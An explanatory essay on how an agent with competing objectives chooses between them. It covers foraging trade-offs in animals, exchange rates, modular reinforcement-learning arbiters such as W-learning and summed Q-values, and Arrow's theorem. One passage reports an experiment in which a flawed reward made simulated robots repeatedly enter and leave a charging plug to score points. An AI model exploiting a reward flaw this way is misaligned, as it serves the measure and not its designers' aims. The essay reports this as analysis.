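# How an agent with several objectives decides between them: higher-level objectives and intrinsic value

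## What is a conflict between objectives inside one agent?

An animal that must find food and avoid predators has two objectives, and sometimes no single action is best for both. This is a conflict between objectives inside one agent. An agent is anything that chooses its actions as a single unit, whether a person, an animal or a machine. Decision theory and the philosophy of practical reason offer two broad ways to settle such a conflict. One uses a higher-level objective to rank or weigh the competing objectives. The other holds that one thing is valuable for its own sake and that the competing objectives matter because they lead to it.

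Lima and Dill (1990), in *Behavioral decisions made under the risk of predation*, describe a camouflaged animal that escapes the notice of predators as long as it keeps still, but has to move to find food and mates. An animal in a burrow or a thicket has the same problem. As *Leaving safety to visit a feeding site* points out, an animal in a refuge is safe but cannot forage there, and it must eat before it starves. The psychologist Mark Muraven (2017), in *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System*, describes the general condition, for both people and machines, as "agents can only do one thing at a time".

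### A rabbit's four options

Suppose a hungry rabbit can spend the next hour in one of four places. A fox hunts nearby, and the best grass grows in the open.

| Place | Food found (units) | Chance of surviving the hour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Burrow | 0 | 100 |
| Hedge | 3 | 98 |
| Cart track | 2 | 95 |
| Meadow | 8 | 90 |

Each column of numbers is a local utility, which measures how well things go by one objective alone. The rabbit should go to the meadow according to the food column, but stay in the burrow according to the survival column.

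The hedge offers more food and less danger than the cart track, so nobody who cared about those two things would pick the track. Decision theorists say that the hedge Pareto-dominates the track. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) gives the usual definition, which says that one option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The test is attractive because it requires knowing only how the options rank on each objective, not how much grass a given risk of death is worth.

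For the same reason, dominance soon stops helping. Among the burrow, hedge and meadow, any option with more food is less safe, so dominance can't rank any of the three pairs. *Multi-objective optimisation via the R2 utilities* (2023) describes the Pareto ordering as partial, meaning that it leaves some options unranked against each other. An agent's objectives conflict, then, when no available option is at least as good as all the others on every objective. Removing the dominated options does not resolve this conflict.

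An exchange rate would go further. It states how much of one objective the agent will give up for a unit of another. Going from the burrow to the hedge gains 3 units of food for 2 points of survival, or two thirds of a point per unit. Going on from the hedge to the meadow gains 5 more units for 8 points, or 1.6 points per unit. A rabbit that will pay at most half a point per unit therefore stays at home, one that will pay a full point goes to the hedge, and one that will pay two points goes to the meadow. The same result comes from adding survival to food multiplied by the rate *r*:

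score = survival + *r* × food

With *r* = 1, the burrow scores 100, the hedge 101 and the meadow 98. Combining several scores into one number like this is called scalarisation. The cart track does not score highest at any positive rate, but the choice among the other three depends entirely on *r*, which the table does not give. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* notes that in most settings nobody knows the right scalarisation function in advance.

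Unlike dominance, the sum also assumes comparability, which means that gains on two local utilities can be measured against each other. If someone recounted the food in half-units, the hedge would score 6 and the meadow 16. The hedge would still dominate the track, but adding at a rate of one would now send the rabbit to the meadow, by 106 to 104, although nothing in the field had changed. A rate therefore has to be stated with its units, and it needs a justification. In *The Possible Incommensurability of Utilities and the Learning of Goals*, Edmonds doubts that one agent's utilities must always have a common measure.

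Biologists have nevertheless measured such rates in fish. Grand and Dill (1997), in *The energetic equivalence of cover to juvenile coho salmon (Oncorhynchus kisutch)*, put twelve groups of eight young salmon into an artificial stream with two feeding patches, one of which supplied about twice as much food as the other. When the patches differed only in food, the fish spread themselves in proportion to it, after the researchers allowed for some fish competing better than others. The researchers then plunged a cardboard kingfisher into the water several times and put a shelter over the poorer patch, and a larger share of the fish used that patch. From the size of the shift, the researchers calculated how much extra food in the open patch should cancel the attraction of cover, which averaged 40.6 prey items per group. When they added that food, the fish returned to roughly their earlier distribution.

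That is better evidence than a rate inferred from a single choice, because the calculation predicted what the fish would do in a further trial. But the result may not hold for other fish or conditions, since the figure varied markedly from group to group and the calculation assumed, among other things, that each extra item of food is worth as much to a fish as the last. Earlier work on guppies found that the rate also depends on the animal's sex and diet. In *A Determination of the Energetic Equivalence of the Risk of Predation*, Abrahams and Dill (1989) offered the fish a safe feeder and a risky one at three levels of diet. At the middle level, risk influenced the females' choice most and the males' choice least.

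When a machine learns by trial and error, a reward is the number it receives after a step, and a Q-value is its estimate of the future reward from taking a given action in a given state. In *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, Simpkins and Isbell (2019) trained a simulated rabbit to find food and avoid a wolf. The rabbit had a separate module for each task, where a module is a part of an agent that learns or acts for one local utility. The food module received 1.0 for a meal and −0.1 for every step without one, while the wolf module received −1.0 for meeting the wolf and 0.1 for every step without meeting it. They discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step.

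Suppose food lies three steps away, with the wolf beside it. Counting just those three steps, the food module's Q-value is −0.1 − 0.09 + 0.81 = 0.62 for setting out and −0.271 for staying put. The wolf module's Q-values have the opposite signs, −0.62 for setting out and 0.271 for staying. Both modules may have learned their own task perfectly, but their highest Q-values are for different actions, and the rabbit can take only one.

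### Conflicts that knowledge or a better plan removes

Some hard choices of this kind come from ignorance rather than from a conflict between the objectives themselves. Lima and Dill break the risk of predation into three factors: the rate *a* at which predator and prey meet, the probability *d* that a meeting ends in death, and the time *T* the animal spends exposed. If meetings occur at random at a steady rate, the chance of death is 1 − e^(−*adT*). If there is one meeting every two hours on average, and each carries a one in five chance of death, the chance of death during an hour in the open is about 9.5 per cent, close to the figure for the meadow.

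Suppose the rabbit learns that the fox has left the district. The rate *a* falls to zero, and the meadow scores 8 and 100 and dominates every other place on the list. The conflict existed only in the rabbit's estimates. Such information can be hard to interpret, however. Lima and Dill observe that a recent sighting is a sign of danger if the predator tends to linger, but may be a sign of temporary safety if it patrols a regular route.

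A better plan can also shrink the conflict by adding an option that nobody had considered. *The ecology of human fear: survival optimization and the nervous system* reports that ground squirrels sometimes eat food where they find it, but carry it to the safety of a tree when the tree is close, even though carrying uses energy. If the rabbit could snatch grass from the meadow and eat it underground, it might score 7 for food and 99 for survival, which would beat the hedge on both. Some conflict would remain, because this plan would still be one point less safe than the burrow and provide one unit less food than the meadow.

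In one of Muraven's examples, a rescuer can either swim out to a drowning person or throw a rope. The rescuer has one objective and two means, and which means is better is a question of fact. In another, the desire to explore conflicts with the desire for safety. These are two objectives, and Muraven thinks that compromises can reduce the conflict between them but never reconcile them. To test whether a conflict is between objectives, an agent can settle every fact about what each option would lead to and list every plan it could carry out. If no option is then at least as good as the rest on every objective, the conflict is between the objectives, and studying the options further will not remove it.

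The weight that the agent puts on each objective may still change. Lima and Dill report that dark-eyed juncos, small North American birds, began feeding in the dangerous dim light of early morning only when they could stay close to cover or their energy reserves were very low. A starving junco may accept a risk that a well-fed one would avoid, even if the danger is the same for both.

### Builder and Wrecker

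Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, thought of the mind as a society of simple parts. In *Conflict*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*, he imagines a child playing with blocks. One part of the child's mind, Builder, puts towers up, and another, Wrecker, knocks them down. When there is nothing to smash, Wrecker gets Builder to build a tower. They conflict when the tower is tall enough for Wrecker but Builder is still set on making it taller, and Minsky asks who could settle that dispute.

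Neither Builder nor Wrecker is in a position to settle their conflict. Builder's measure favors putting the tower up and Wrecker's favors knocking it down, so deciding by either measure just lets that side win. Minsky says the simplest policy would be to let Wrecker decide, since it started the building, but he finds it more realistic that a third part, Play-with-Blocks, set both to work. Play-with-Blocks is a natural candidate to decide between them because its concern covers both building and wrecking.

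Play-with-Blocks itself competes with Play-with-Dolls and Play-with-Animals, and at a higher level Play competes with Eat and Sleep. Minsky supposes that conflicts tend to move up through these levels. A long dispute over the tower weakens Play-with-Blocks against its rivals, then weakens Play, until Eat or Sleep takes over. In *Glossary of Terms*, Minsky calls this the Principle of Non-Compromise, which holds that parts that cannot resolve a conflict soon lose control to others. The principle plausibly explains how a child comes to leave the blocks and go to bed, but it doesn't determine how tall the tower should have been.

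### Two ways of settling it, and two questions about each

The upward search can end in a higher-level objective, which the agent uses to rank or weigh its other objectives. For the rabbit, this might be to live as long as possible. If a unit of food and a point of survival each add a day to its expected life, the exchange rate is one, and the rabbit should go to the hedge. Simpkins and Isbell had this sort of objective in mind when they wrote, "Why avoid predator, why eat? To live longer."

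The same words could express the second option, on which living longer has intrinsic value, meaning that it is worth having for its own sake. Food and safety then matter only as much as they contribute to a long life. Both options can lead an agent to spend the same hour under the same hedge, but only the second is meant to explain why the local objectives were worth pursuing in the first place. A programmer can give a machine a higher-level objective without believing that anything good happens when the machine achieves it.

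This is why it helps to separate two questions. The first is what the arbiter is, meaning the rule or part of the agent that actually decides which objective wins. The second is what gives the arbiter's decision authority, so that the agent ought to follow it. If a man resolves at noon to give up smoking but lights a cigarette at six, his arbiter has decided in favor of the craving, but that doesn't settle whether he ought to have followed the decision.

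Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century Anglican bishop, built his moral psychology on this distinction. In *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel*, he defends what he calls the natural supremacy of conscience. In the third sermon, he compares a person to a state. "Power and strength prevailing over authority" violates a state's constitution, and he holds that something similar happens in a person when a passion overrules reflection. One can accept the distinction and still doubt that conscience has this authority, because that claim needs a separate reason.

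We can ask for a further reason behind any such reason. Philosophers call this the regress problem and have mostly studied it for beliefs. In *Infinitism*, Klein describes someone giving a reason for a belief, then a reason for that reason, and so on. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology*, such a chain can stop at a reason with nothing behind it, return to a reason already given, or go on forever without repeating. A chain that stops looks arbitrary at the point where it stops. Klein explains that a circle seems a poor basis for accepting anything, and that an endless chain seems to gain nothing because it always needs one more reason. Some philosophers still accept the endless chain, and *The Regress Problem* reports their view that it is less troublesome than it seems.

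The same pattern applies to objectives as to beliefs if we ask "why should this objective win?" instead of "why believe this?". A higher-level objective can conflict with others at its own level, as Play does with Eat and Sleep. The agent must then find a still higher objective, reason in a circle, or let one objective win without a further reason. An intrinsic value is meant to end this chain of reasons, so its defender has to explain why the chain may stop there without appealing to a further value or to the objectives it was supposed to support.

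## Can the objectives settle the conflict among themselves?

If an agent's modules could settle their own conflicts, it would need no higher-level objective, and so no justification for one. Humphrys (1997), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, tried to build such an agent. He gave each module its own rewards and Q-values, so that any one of them could run the whole body alone. At every step, each module proposes the action with its highest Q-value and attaches a number to the proposal. A simple gate then selects the proposal with the highest number.

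This agent still has an arbiter, because the gate decides which module wins. But the gate has no objective of its own. It only compares the modules' numbers, so the outcome depends on how the modules produce them.

### Three rules and where they disagree

The simplest rule chooses the action with the highest Q-value from any single module. Under Humphrys's own rule, W-learning, each module estimates how much worse it would do if the body followed another module's proposal, and the module with the largest expected loss wins. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) uses a third rule, in which an arbiter adds up all the modules' Q-values for each possible action and takes the action with the largest sum.

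Humphrys compares the first two rules on a case with two modules and two actions:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Q-value for the first module | 1.1 | 1 |
| Q-value for the second module | 0 | 0.9 |
| Highest single Q-value | 1.1 | 1 |
| Largest loss to either module | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Sum of Q-values | 1.1 | 1.9 |

The highest Q-value in the table is 1.1, so the first rule picks action 1 and the second module gets nothing. Under the loss rule, the first module would lose only 0.1 if the body took action 2, while the second would lose 0.9 if it took action 1, so the second module wins and the body takes action 2. The sum also favors action 2, by 1.9 to 1.1.

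In ordinary terms, an animal on its way to food could stop for a drink and lose almost nothing, but the highest-Q rule makes it walk past the water. Giving the second module bigger rewards would fix this case but not the rule. Humphrys imagines another situation in which the roles are reversed, and the second module could make a small detour for the first. If we multiply the second module's Q-values by 1.25, it wins the first situation by 1.125 to 1.1. But it then wins the reversed situation by an even wider margin than before, and the first module gets nothing there.

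The loss rule and the sum can favor different actions when there are more modules. Suppose one module values action 1 at 10 and action 2 at 0, while six others value action 1 at 3 and action 2 at 5. The sums are 28 and 30, so adding favors action 2. The loss rule favors action 1, because the first module would otherwise lose 10, while none of the others would lose more than 2. Humphrys thinks action 1 is the better choice. A gap as large as 10 suggests that the first module will not get another chance soon, whereas the other six can probably recover their small losses later.

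Humphrys also gives a case in which adding the values suits more modules than the loss rule does. Three modules value one action at 0.99, 0.99 and 1, and a fourth values it at 0. Another action is worth 1 to the fourth module and 0 to the rest. Adding picks the first action, which suits three of the four. Under the loss rule, the fourth module can take control with a loss of 1, and no other module has a larger loss to take it back. Humphrys expects such cases to be rare, because a moment that is critical for one module will usually be routine for the others. This may be true of many environments, but the rule doesn't guarantee it. In a drought, an animal's needs for food, water and shade could all become critical at once.

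### How a module learns what it stands to lose

When modules share the same set of actions, finding the loss is a subtraction. The module takes the Q-value of its own proposal and subtracts its Q-value for the winning action. When they do not share actions, a module may have no Q-value for what another module does, and it has to learn the loss from experience. After every step on which another module wins, it takes a sample:

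loss = Q-value of its own proposal − (reward it received + *γ* × its best Q-value in the new state)

Here *γ* is the discount factor. The module's number, its W-value, moves toward the average of these samples. It ends up low if the action taken in that state makes little difference to the module's rewards, or if the winner's action happens to serve the module's objective too. In one of Humphrys's robots, the module for identifying people hardly ever competed, because the module for following strangers already took the robot up to anyone it had not identified.

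The winning module does not update its number. If it did, the number would fall toward zero, because the module loses nothing when it wins. Another module would then overtake it, and control would pass back and forth forever. Humphrys also rejects a rule under which every losing module keeps raising its number, because the modules would keep overtaking one another without end.

Negotiated W-learning does the same job within a single step, provided that the modules share a set of actions. A randomly chosen module leads first, with its number set to zero. Every other module calculates what it would lose if the leader's proposed action were taken. If the largest of these losses exceeds the leader's number, the module with that loss becomes the leader, the loss becomes its number, and the others calculate again. The process stops when no module's loss exceeds the leader's number. With *n* modules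 it takes at most *n* + 1 rounds, and in Humphrys's test with eight modules it took 2.3 on average.

The result can depend on which module starts. In one of his examples, module 1 would lose 3 if module 2 won, module 2 would lose 9 if module 3 won, and no other combination causes a loss. If module 2 starts, module 1 takes over with a loss of 3 and keeps the lead. If module 3 starts, module 2 takes over with a loss of 9, and module 1's loss of 3 is too small to displace it. Module 1 then loses 3, although its own proposal would have caused no loss to any module. The negotiation never tries that proposal because it stops as soon as no other module has a loss large enough to displace the leader.

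### The House Robot

Humphrys tested these ideas on a simulated domestic robot that had to pick up dirt, put out fires, follow strangers, keep out of the family's way, and return to a plug to recharge and empty its bag. The house was a 15-by-15 grid, and the program rearranged its walls every 700 steps. The robot could detect the direction of nearby things but not their distance, and it had no memory.

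A global reward function scored its behavior. The robot earned 5 points for putting out a fire, 1 for picking up dirt and 0.1 for reaching the plug. It lost 1 point for getting in the family's way and smaller amounts for every step on which a fire burned or a stranger went unwatched. Humphrys ran each finished robot for 20,000 steps and reported its average score per 100 steps. The best scores were:

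| Method | Points per 100 steps |
|---|---|
| One learner trained on the global reward | 6.285 |
| Hand-coded hierarchy | 8.612 |
| W-learning, each module seeing only its own part of the situation | 13.446 |
| Modules under a switch trained on the global reward | 13.641 |
| W-learning, each module's W-values covering the full situation | 14.871 |
| Highest Q-value wins | 15.313 |
| Negotiated W-learning | 18.212 |

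The hand-coded program dealt with fires first, then people, then a full bag and finally dirt. Its low score suggests that a fixed order of priority worked poorly in this house. A good robot had to interleave its jobs, for instance by picking up dirt on the way to something else.

The single learner's low score is evidence that one big problem was harder to learn than several small ones, not that the global reward was the wrong thing to pursue. The learner had to estimate values for 10.8 million combinations of situation and action using nine small neural networks of ten hidden units each. Humphrys says that no method could beat learning from the global reward if the robot could observe everything relevant, store a separate value for every combination and practice without limit.

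These are historical results from one artificial world, and Humphrys did not regard them as definitive. He thinks the highest-Q rule did well because the house contained few situations like his two-action case. Most actions were movements, and two movements that were almost equally good for one module usually pointed in similar directions, so they were almost equally good for the others too. He did not test adding the Q-values.

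### Where the exchange rates came from

All three rules compare one module's numbers with another's, so they depend on those numbers being comparable. In the two-action case, suppose a programmer divides the second module's rewards by ten. Its Q-values become 0 for action 1 and 0.09 for action 2, so action 2 is still better for that module. But its possible loss of 0.09 is now less than the first module's 0.1, so the loss rule switches to action 1. Summing the Q-values now favors action 1 too, by 1.1 to 1.09. The size of a module's rewards acts as an exchange rate, much as the choice of units for the rabbit's food did.

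Humphrys proves this for the simple modules in his robot, each of which received a reward *r* for one kind of event and 0 otherwise. Changing *r* doesn't change what such a module proposes, but only multiplies its Q-values and so its strength in the competition. One of the eight modules received its reward on every step that left the nearest visible wall in the same direction as before. Humphrys points out that if its reward were 1 and all the others were 0.001, the robot would spend all its time standing still with a wall in sight.

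He therefore needed eight suitable reward sizes and found them with a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly keeps and recombines the best candidates. For each rule, the search ran for 30 generations of 60 reward combinations each. The robot's score on the global reward function decided which combinations survived. The modules never used that function while they learned or competed, but he had used it to choose how strongly each one competed.

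The selected rewards differed widely from one rule to another. In the best robot under the highest-Q rule, the fire module received 1.00 for putting out a fire and the dirt module received 0.93 for picking up dirt. In the best robot under negotiated W-learning, the figures were 0.34 and 0.87. The reward for a fire was slightly higher than the reward for dirt in the first robot and about two fifths as high in the second, although the global function gave 5 points for a fire and 1 for dirt in both cases. Some of the difference may be luck, since Humphrys found in an earlier version of the experiment that good combinations were spread widely across the possibilities. Even so, nobody could have worked out these rewards from the fire and dirt modules alone.

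In that earlier version, the global function also mistakenly gave a full point for arriving at the plug. The highest-scoring behavior was then to jump in and out of the plug over and over, and robots run by W-learning scored up to 29.590 points per 100 steps. Competition among the modules did not correct the error, because the search had chosen their strengths to suit the flawed function.

Humphrys replies that he used an explicit global function so that he could compare his methods with learners that require one, but that the modules do not need it. Living things have no such function to learn from either. Their environment tests them only implicitly, by whether they survive. A designer could likewise let robots compete to survive, or watch a robot at work and strengthen whichever module seemed to be losing too often.

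The reply does show that an agent need not contain a formula for its overall good. An animal can have hunger and fear in workable proportions without representing what those proportions are for. But natural selection sets the animal's proportions, as the genetic algorithm set the robot's, and in the third case a designer sets them by adjusting the modules by hand. Humphrys accepts that these alternatives are in some ways a search for the global reward function. They explain how an arbiter could come to have good exchange rates between objectives, but the competition among the objectives did not produce those rates. An animal's survival under certain rates also does not settle whether it ought to follow them.

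Humphrys rejected one way to avoid outside rates, which is to measure each module on its own scale, for example by how many standard deviations its favorite action lies above its average. With only two actions, the one a module prefers is always exactly one standard deviation above the average, so both modules in his two-action case would score 1 and the rule could not choose between them. With more actions the method can choose, but it fixes the modules' relative strengths in advance, whatever is at stake for each. A rule that used only each module's ranking of the actions would need no common scale, though an impossibility theorem limits what such rules can do.

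### Why adding depends on how the modules learn

Adding Q-values has another problem, even when all the rewards are on the same scale. Ordinary Q-learning estimates the reward a module will receive if the body takes a certain action now and then follows that module's best plan. But other modules may determine the next action, so the body may never follow that plan.

Suppose a rabbit sits where three tunnels meet. Food, water and dry bedding each lie one step away, at the ends of different tunnels. Each module receives a reward of 1 the first time the rabbit reaches that module's goal and nothing otherwise, and the discount factor is 0.9. Going to the food is worth 1 to the food module and 0.81 to each of the others, because the rabbit would have to return to the junction and could reach their goals only on the third step. The sum is 2.62 for each of the three tunnels.

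Staying put is worth 0.9 to every module, because each Q-value assumes the rabbit will go to that module's goal on the next step. The sum is 2.7, so the rabbit stays. On the next step nothing has changed, so it stays again, and it never gets food, water or bedding. Humphrys describes this kind of dithering in general terms. The summed Q-values predict what would happen if the body followed several plans at once, which it cannot do.

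The highest-Q rule and negotiated W-learning both avoid the trap, because they choose only among actions that some module proposes, and no module proposes staying put. A version of the loss rule that compares every available action and takes the one whose largest loss is smallest would also fail at the junction, though Humphrys expected it to do even better. It would stay put, because that gives each module a loss of 0.1, while entering any tunnel gives two of them a loss of 0.19.

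A different learning method removes the false assumption. It goes by the name Sarsa, from the sequence of state, action, reward, next state and next action. The two methods differ in what they add to the reward just received:

Q-learning: reward + *γ* × the module's best Q-value in the next state

Sarsa: reward + *γ* × the module's Q-value for the action the body actually takes next

If the rabbit stays put twice in a row, a Sarsa module learns that staying leads to more staying. When each module fully replaces its old estimate with the new one, its value for staying drops from 0.9 to 0.81 after one update. The sum across modules falls to 2.43, below the 2.62 for entering a tunnel, so the rabbit moves.

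When every module learns by Sarsa, all the modules predict their rewards from the same behavior, namely what the whole body does. If they also use the same discount factor, the sum of their predictions is a prediction of the sum of their rewards, so it makes sense to choose the action with the largest sum. Russell and Zimdars report that the agent reaches a globally optimal policy when every module uses Sarsa, and a suboptimal one when every module uses Q-learning. Rothkopf and Ballard (2010), in *Credit assignment in multiple goal embodied visuomotor behavior*, chose Sarsa because the body might not take the action that a given module rated highest.

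The optimum in this result depends on the rewards being summed. If a programmer doubles the food module's rewards, Sarsa will lead the agent to the best policy for the new total, which may be different. Sarsa corrects the modules' predictions of what will happen, but it cannot determine how much a meal should count relative to a drink.

### Modules against a single learner

A later experiment did compare adding with a single learner of the same size. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, simulated an animal that had to keep four internal levels, such as water and glucose, close to a target of 5 each. The four resources that raised these levels lay around the corners of a grid. The animal started in the middle with every level at 0.5. Each level fell by 0.004 per step, and the animal had a single life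 of 30,000 steps in which to learn.

The single learner received one reward that combined all four levels. The modular agent had a separate network for each level and added their Q-values. Each agent had about 1.09 million parameters in total, and both used a discount factor of 0.5, which the researchers picked because it suited the single learner best.

Learners of this kind usually begin with random moves to find out what the world contains. Dulberg and colleagues varied the length of this period from 1 step to 10,000. The single learner did better with a longer period, but the modular agent needed only one random step to do as well as the best single learners or better. The researchers suggest that conflict between the modules makes the agent explore, because when the water module determines the move, it takes the agent to places that the food module alone would not have visited.

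Halfway through, at step 15,000, they also fixed one level at 20, a value that neither agent had met before. Across 50 runs of each agent, the single learner got worse at controlling the other three levels and did not clearly recover, while the modular agent kept them near their targets. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023) reports similar advantages for modular agents in a wider range of simulated environments, and reports that they coped well as the number of conflicting needs increased.

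This is good evidence that separate modules can learn faster and adapt better, but weaker evidence that they can settle a conflict by themselves, because the researchers put all four modules on the same reward scale before learning began. Their levels had the same starting point, target and rate of decline, and the same formula turned each shortfall into a reward. Being two units short of water therefore counted as much as being two units short of glucose.

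The comparison also changed the reward as well as the number of learners. The single learner's reward was not the sum of the four modules' rewards, because the homeostatic drive formula gives extra weight to the largest shortfall, and this could explain some of the difference in performance. The modules also used a form of Q-learning, which Russell and Zimdars found to be suboptimal when an arbiter adds the results. The low discount factor may have reduced this problem. At 0.5 per step, a reward five steps later than another counts for only about 3 per cent as much, so false assumptions about the distant future had little influence on the sum.

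Rothkopf and Ballard study a harder problem, in which the agent gets one global reward at each step instead of a separate reward for each module. Each module has to learn how much of the global reward to credit to itself, and to make this possible, every module has access to the sum of the other active modules' reward estimates. In one test, a simulated person walks along a sidewalk, picks up litter and avoids obstacles. The modules' rewards become comparable because they are all estimated as shares of the same total. But the global reward already fixes how much a piece of litter is worth relative to a collision.

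## What must be assumed before separate objectives can be combined?

Humphrys's rules all compared numbers, and something outside the modules had to set the size of those numbers. An agent could try to avoid this by using only the order in which each objective ranks the options. The objectives would then be like voters, and the agent's decision like the result of an election.

Suppose a rabbit has to choose one of three places to dig a burrow, and judges them by nearby food, safety and dryness:

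| Objective | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | A | B | C |
| Safety | B | C | A |
| Dryness | C | A | B |

Under majority rule, one place ranks above another if it ranks higher on most of the objectives. A ranks above B on food and dryness, and B ranks above C on food and safety. But C ranks above A on safety and dryness, so the combined ranking is circular and every place ranks below one of the others.

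If the rabbit compares the places in pairs and drops the loser each time, the result depends on which pair it compares first. If it starts with A and B, it drops B and then prefers C to A. If it starts with B and C, it drops C and then prefers A to B. It always chooses the place it considers last. A rabbit that could move at any time would be even worse off, because wherever it settled, a majority of its objectives would favor moving somewhere else.

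Awarding points by rank avoids the circle. With two points for the best place and one for the middle, each place gets three points, and the rabbit can pick any of them. But under a points system, adding other places can reverse the choice between A and B even if their order on each objective stays the same. Suppose only A and B are available, A is better for food and dryness, and B is better for safety. With one point for the better place, A wins by 2 to 1. Now suppose there are also two bad places, C and D. From best to worst, the order is A, B, C, D for food and dryness, and B, C, D, A for safety. With three points for the best place, two for the next and one for the third, A gets 6 points and B gets 7, so the rabbit switches to B.

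### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every rule based on rankings has some fault of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* gives four conditions that such a rule might reasonably have to meet. Applied to one agent, they are:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted Domain | The rule works for every coherent combination of rankings. |
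| Weak Pareto | If every objective ranks A above B, so does the agent. |
| Non-Dictatorship | No single objective gets its way on every pair regardless of the others. |
| Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives | The agent's ranking of A and B depends only on how its objectives rank A and B. |

Arrow also required the result to be an ordering, with no cycles (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this Social Ordering). With at least two objectives and at least three options, no rule meets all these requirements. Majority rule can produce a cycle, and adding up points violates Independence. The four conditions come from a later version of the theorem. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that Arrow's 1950 paper had two other conditions in place of unanimity.

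The proof uses the rabbit's circle. Say that a group of objectives carries A over B if the agent ranks A above B whenever everything in the group does and every other objective ranks B above A. By Weak Pareto, all the objectives together carry every pair. Take the smallest group that carries any pair at all, and call that pair B over C. If the group has more than one member, we can split it into two parts and suppose these rankings:

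| Objectives | Ranking |
|---|---|
| First part of the group | A, B, C |
| Second part of the group | B, C, A |
| All the others | C, A, B |

The whole group ranks B above C, so the agent does too. If the agent also ranks A above C, the first part has carried that pair alone, because everything else ranks C above A. Otherwise, the agent ranks C at least as high as A, and since it ranks B above C, it must rank B above A. Only the second part ranks B above A, so it has carried that pair alone. In both cases a smaller group carries a pair, which contradicts the assumption that we started with the smallest such group. The smallest group must therefore be a single objective.

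That objective then determines the agent's ranking of other pairs too. Suppose the agent ranks A above C when food does, even if every other objective ranks C above A. Let D be any other option, and suppose food ranks the three in the order A, C, D, while every other objective ranks C above both A and D. The agent ranks A above C by assumption, and C above D because every objective does, so it must rank A above D. But the other objectives could have ranked A and D either way. By Independence, the agent therefore ranks A above D whenever food does, however the other objectives rank them. Repeating the argument for other pairs shows that food is a dictator.

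Scores can record how strongly an objective favors one option, which a ranking cannot, but Arrow's theorem still applies to scores if each objective has its own arbitrary unit and zero. The economist Amartya Sen showed this in an extension of the theorem. Suppose food scores two options at 10 and 6. Because the unit and zero are arbitrary, we can subtract 6 and divide by 4, and the resulting scores of 1 and 0 describe the same facts. If safety scores the same options at 1 and 4, we can subtract 1 and divide by 3 to get 0 and 1. Independence allows the agent to look only at these two options, so it can learn only which one each objective favors. A ranking gives the same information, so Arrow's theorem applies. To tell whether a gap of 4 is large, the agent would need a third point for comparison, which Independence rules out.

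### The version for modular agents

*On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming* (Bhat, Isbell and Mateas, 2006) applies Arrow's theorem to agents made of modules. Simpkins and Isbell list five conditions for the arbiter and state that no arbiter can meet them all if there are three or more actions. Four correspond to Arrow's, with modules as the voters and actions as the candidates: the arbiter should handle any set of modules, choose an action that every module prefers, ignore irrelevant alternatives and not let one module always determine the choice. The fifth is scale invariance: rescaling any module's Q-values should not change the arbiter's choice.

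Scale invariance matters to programmers who want to combine modules that different people wrote. To test what happens without it, Simpkins and Isbell multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten in their rabbit simulation and had an arbiter add the two modules' Q-values. The wolf module's task was unchanged, but the rabbit settled at a lower score than it did with matching scales.

The theorem requires the independence condition to apply to the arbiter, so that the availability of a third action cannot change how the agent ranks the other two. The list wrongly applies the condition to each module's preferences, where ordinary Q-values already satisfy it.

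The other correction concerns scale invariance, because multiplying a module's Q-values by a constant leaves zero where it was. Suppose all the Q-values are positive, and the arbiter picks the action with the largest product of Q-values across modules. If a programmer multiplies one module's Q-values by ten, every product becomes ten times larger and the choice stays the same. This rule also satisfies unanimity and independence, and no module is a dictator, so it meets all the conditions when the Q-values are positive.

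Multiplying the modules' Q-values fails when values can be negative, as the wolf module's can, because two negative values multiply to a positive number. A cruder rule still works. The arbiter could count how many modules give each action a positive Q-value and take the action with the highest count, letting the first module break ties, then the second, and so on. Multiplying a module's Q-values by a positive number changes neither their signs nor their order, so this rule is scale invariant. It also respects unanimity, compares any two actions without regard to a third, and can overrule any module. It would be a poor way to build an agent, but it shows that the five conditions, as worded, can all be met at once.

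They do if scale invariance also covers moving the zero point, and for Q-values it should. In a task that never ends, adding a constant *c* to every reward raises every Q-value by *c*/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is the discount factor, without changing the module's preferences. A different programmer could have given the wolf module rewards of −1.1 and 0 instead of −1.0 and 0.1. At a discount factor of 0.9, this would lower every Q-value by 1 but describe the same task. An arbiter that accepts modules from anyone should treat the two versions alike. If it has to ignore both units and zero points, Sen's extension applies and the impossibility result holds again.

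### Are the conditions reasonable inside one mind?

The usual objection to dictatorship, that it wrongs the people whose votes never count, does not apply within a single agent, because nobody is wronged when the agent's desire for food overrides its desire for dry ground. An agent could let one objective decide and use the next only to break ties, which would satisfy all of Arrow's conditions except non-dictatorship. In *Impediments to Universal Preference-Based Default Theories*, Doyle and Wellman (1991) adapt Arrow's theorem to a single reasoner whose rules of thumb conflict. They conclude that, if we treat reasoning as a choice between ranked states of belief, we cannot expect to do much better than a rigid order of priority.

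A rigid order can make an agent perform badly, as the low score of Humphrys's hand-coded robot suggested, because the top objective determines the action even when the choice barely affects that objective and greatly affects the others. This is still a reason to want Non-Dictatorship in an agent, but because the reason is practical, we can drop the condition if the alternatives perform worse.

Unrestricted Domain is easier to doubt. An election rule must handle any set of ballots, because voters may rank the candidates however they like. The rankings produced by an agent's objectives are more constrained. Given where the fox hunts, the open meadow cannot rank above the burrow for safety. On this view, an agent has to combine only the rankings that its values actually produce, and arguments that rely on other rankings do not apply to it. Independence would then have less force too. The Stanford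 Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains informally that Independence requires a certain consistency between different sets of rankings, so it would have nothing to constrain if only one set were possible.

This reply works well for a single decision, but less well for a whole life. The rabbit meets new fields, and the place with the best grass may be the safest in one field and the most dangerous in another. Over many decisions, its objectives could produce many different sets of rankings, and an agent that combined each set with a new rule would hardly have a policy.

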